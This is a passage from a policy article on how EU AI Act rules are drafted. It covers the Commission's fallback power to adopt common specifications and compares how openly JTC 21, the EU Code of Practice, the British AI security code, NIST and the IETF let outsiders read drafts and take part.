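The Commission could also write the rules itself. Article 41 of the AI Act allows it to adopt common specifications if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not fit the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. It may do so only if it has cited no suitable standard and expects none within a reasonable time. It must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes civil society and academics as well as companies, and a committee of member states votes on the text. A provider that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good.

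Common specifications would remove several of the charity's problems. The text would be free to read, and the EU's rules on access to documents would apply to the institution that drafted it. The charity could also lobby officials and governments without joining a standards body.

The EU has used common specifications to set numerical limits of the kind that seem to be missing from the cybersecurity draft. Since 2022, they have required makers of standard HIV screening tests to try them on at least 5,000 blood donors, with no more than 0.5% false positives. This shows that public authorities can decide how many errors are acceptable and put the number into law. HIV tests are an easier case, however, because an attacker, unlike a virus, can read the specification and look for a way around it.

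The main drawback of common specifications is that the Commission would need the same technical experts whose shortage it blames for the delay to the standards. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, adds a copyright problem. The Commission would have to either leave out material from international standards, which would weaken global alignment, or reproduce it without paying and risk a legal dispute. The October proposal describes common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure". ΕΕΛΛΑΚ says they should remain a last resort, and reports that critics fear they will become a parallel route that bypasses the standards system.

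The European Parliament also has a limited role in common specifications. According to its summary of plans for a similar power in the law on electrical equipment, Parliament could explain in detail why a specification falls short, and the Commission would then decide whether to amend it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use common specifications for AI.

### Drafting in the open

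Other bodies write AI or security rules with far fewer restrictions on who can read a draft. The table compares them with JTC 21.

| Procedure | Who may read drafts | Who may speak | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Members, and the public during the enquiry | Experts and liaison organisations; others through national bodies | National standards bodies, then the Commission when it cites the standard |
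| Common specifications | The public, usually for four weeks | The advisory forum and anyone who sends comments | The Commission, with a committee of member states |
| EU Code of Practice | Anyone | Registered participants | Independent chairs, then the Commission; each company chooses whether to sign |
| British AI security code | Anyone | Anyone, for about three months | The British government |
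| NIST guidelines | Anyone | Anyone | NIST |
| IETF standards | Anyone | Anyone on the mailing list | Chairs judge whether there is rough consensus; a steering group approves |

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is the most ambitious of these attempts to widen participation. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to help draft it in 2024, including companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and the Commission published three drafts before the final version in July 2025. A charity could join without paying a fee or needing an expert's nomination or a national committee's support.

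Well-staffed companies still had an advantage. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, a deadline far easier to meet for a firm with a policy department. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that the chairs had held separate workshops for model developers, while most other participants had much less opportunity to speak to the chairs. The Commission had a reason for this, since the developers would have to carry out the commitments. The developers also had leverage that charities lacked, because the code is voluntary and each company could refuse to sign, as Meta did.

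Because the drafts were public, outsiders could at least see what changed. The first two included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of optional risks, and rights groups protested. The final code names four risks that companies must always assess. Discrimination is not one of them, although companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Civil society lost most of this argument, but the process was fairly open. In JTC 21, a similar change could happen without the public learning that the earlier wording had existed.

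The British government's call for views is a clearer example of a text growing during a consultation. The version published in May 2024 had 12 principles, and the final code added a thirteenth, on disposing of data and models securely. This matters to job applicants, whose CVs might otherwise remain on an old server, but the request could have come from security companies as easily as from consumer groups. The consultation was also a better opportunity for people elsewhere in Europe than they may have realised, because ETSI later turned the code into a European standard and hardly changed the wording.

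NIST's drafts are free to read, and anyone in any country can email a comment, so a French charity can see more of NIST's unfinished work on recruitment tools than of JTC 21's. But NIST alone decides what to do with the comments, and the case of Dual_EC_DRBG showed that it can ignore them. Publishing the comments helps somewhat, since others can then see which objections the agency ignored.

The IETF goes furthest, because people can follow and join the drafting, not only comment on a finished version. Participants speak as individuals, and there are no formal votes that a company could win by sending more staff. In 2016 an American banking group asked the engineers working on TLS 1.3 to keep an older method of exchanging keys, which banks used to inspect their own traffic. The request came two years after the engineers had decided to drop that method, and they refused it despite the banks'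 money.

Money helps people join early and stay. Many of the most active participants are engineers whose employers, such as Cisco and Google, pay them to work on the same protocols for years. Alissa Cooper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, was one of the few comparable participants from civil society. She was the lead author of the IETF community's 2013 privacy guide for designers of internet protocols, which advises them to consider harm to individuals as well as to systems. She joined Cisco later that year.
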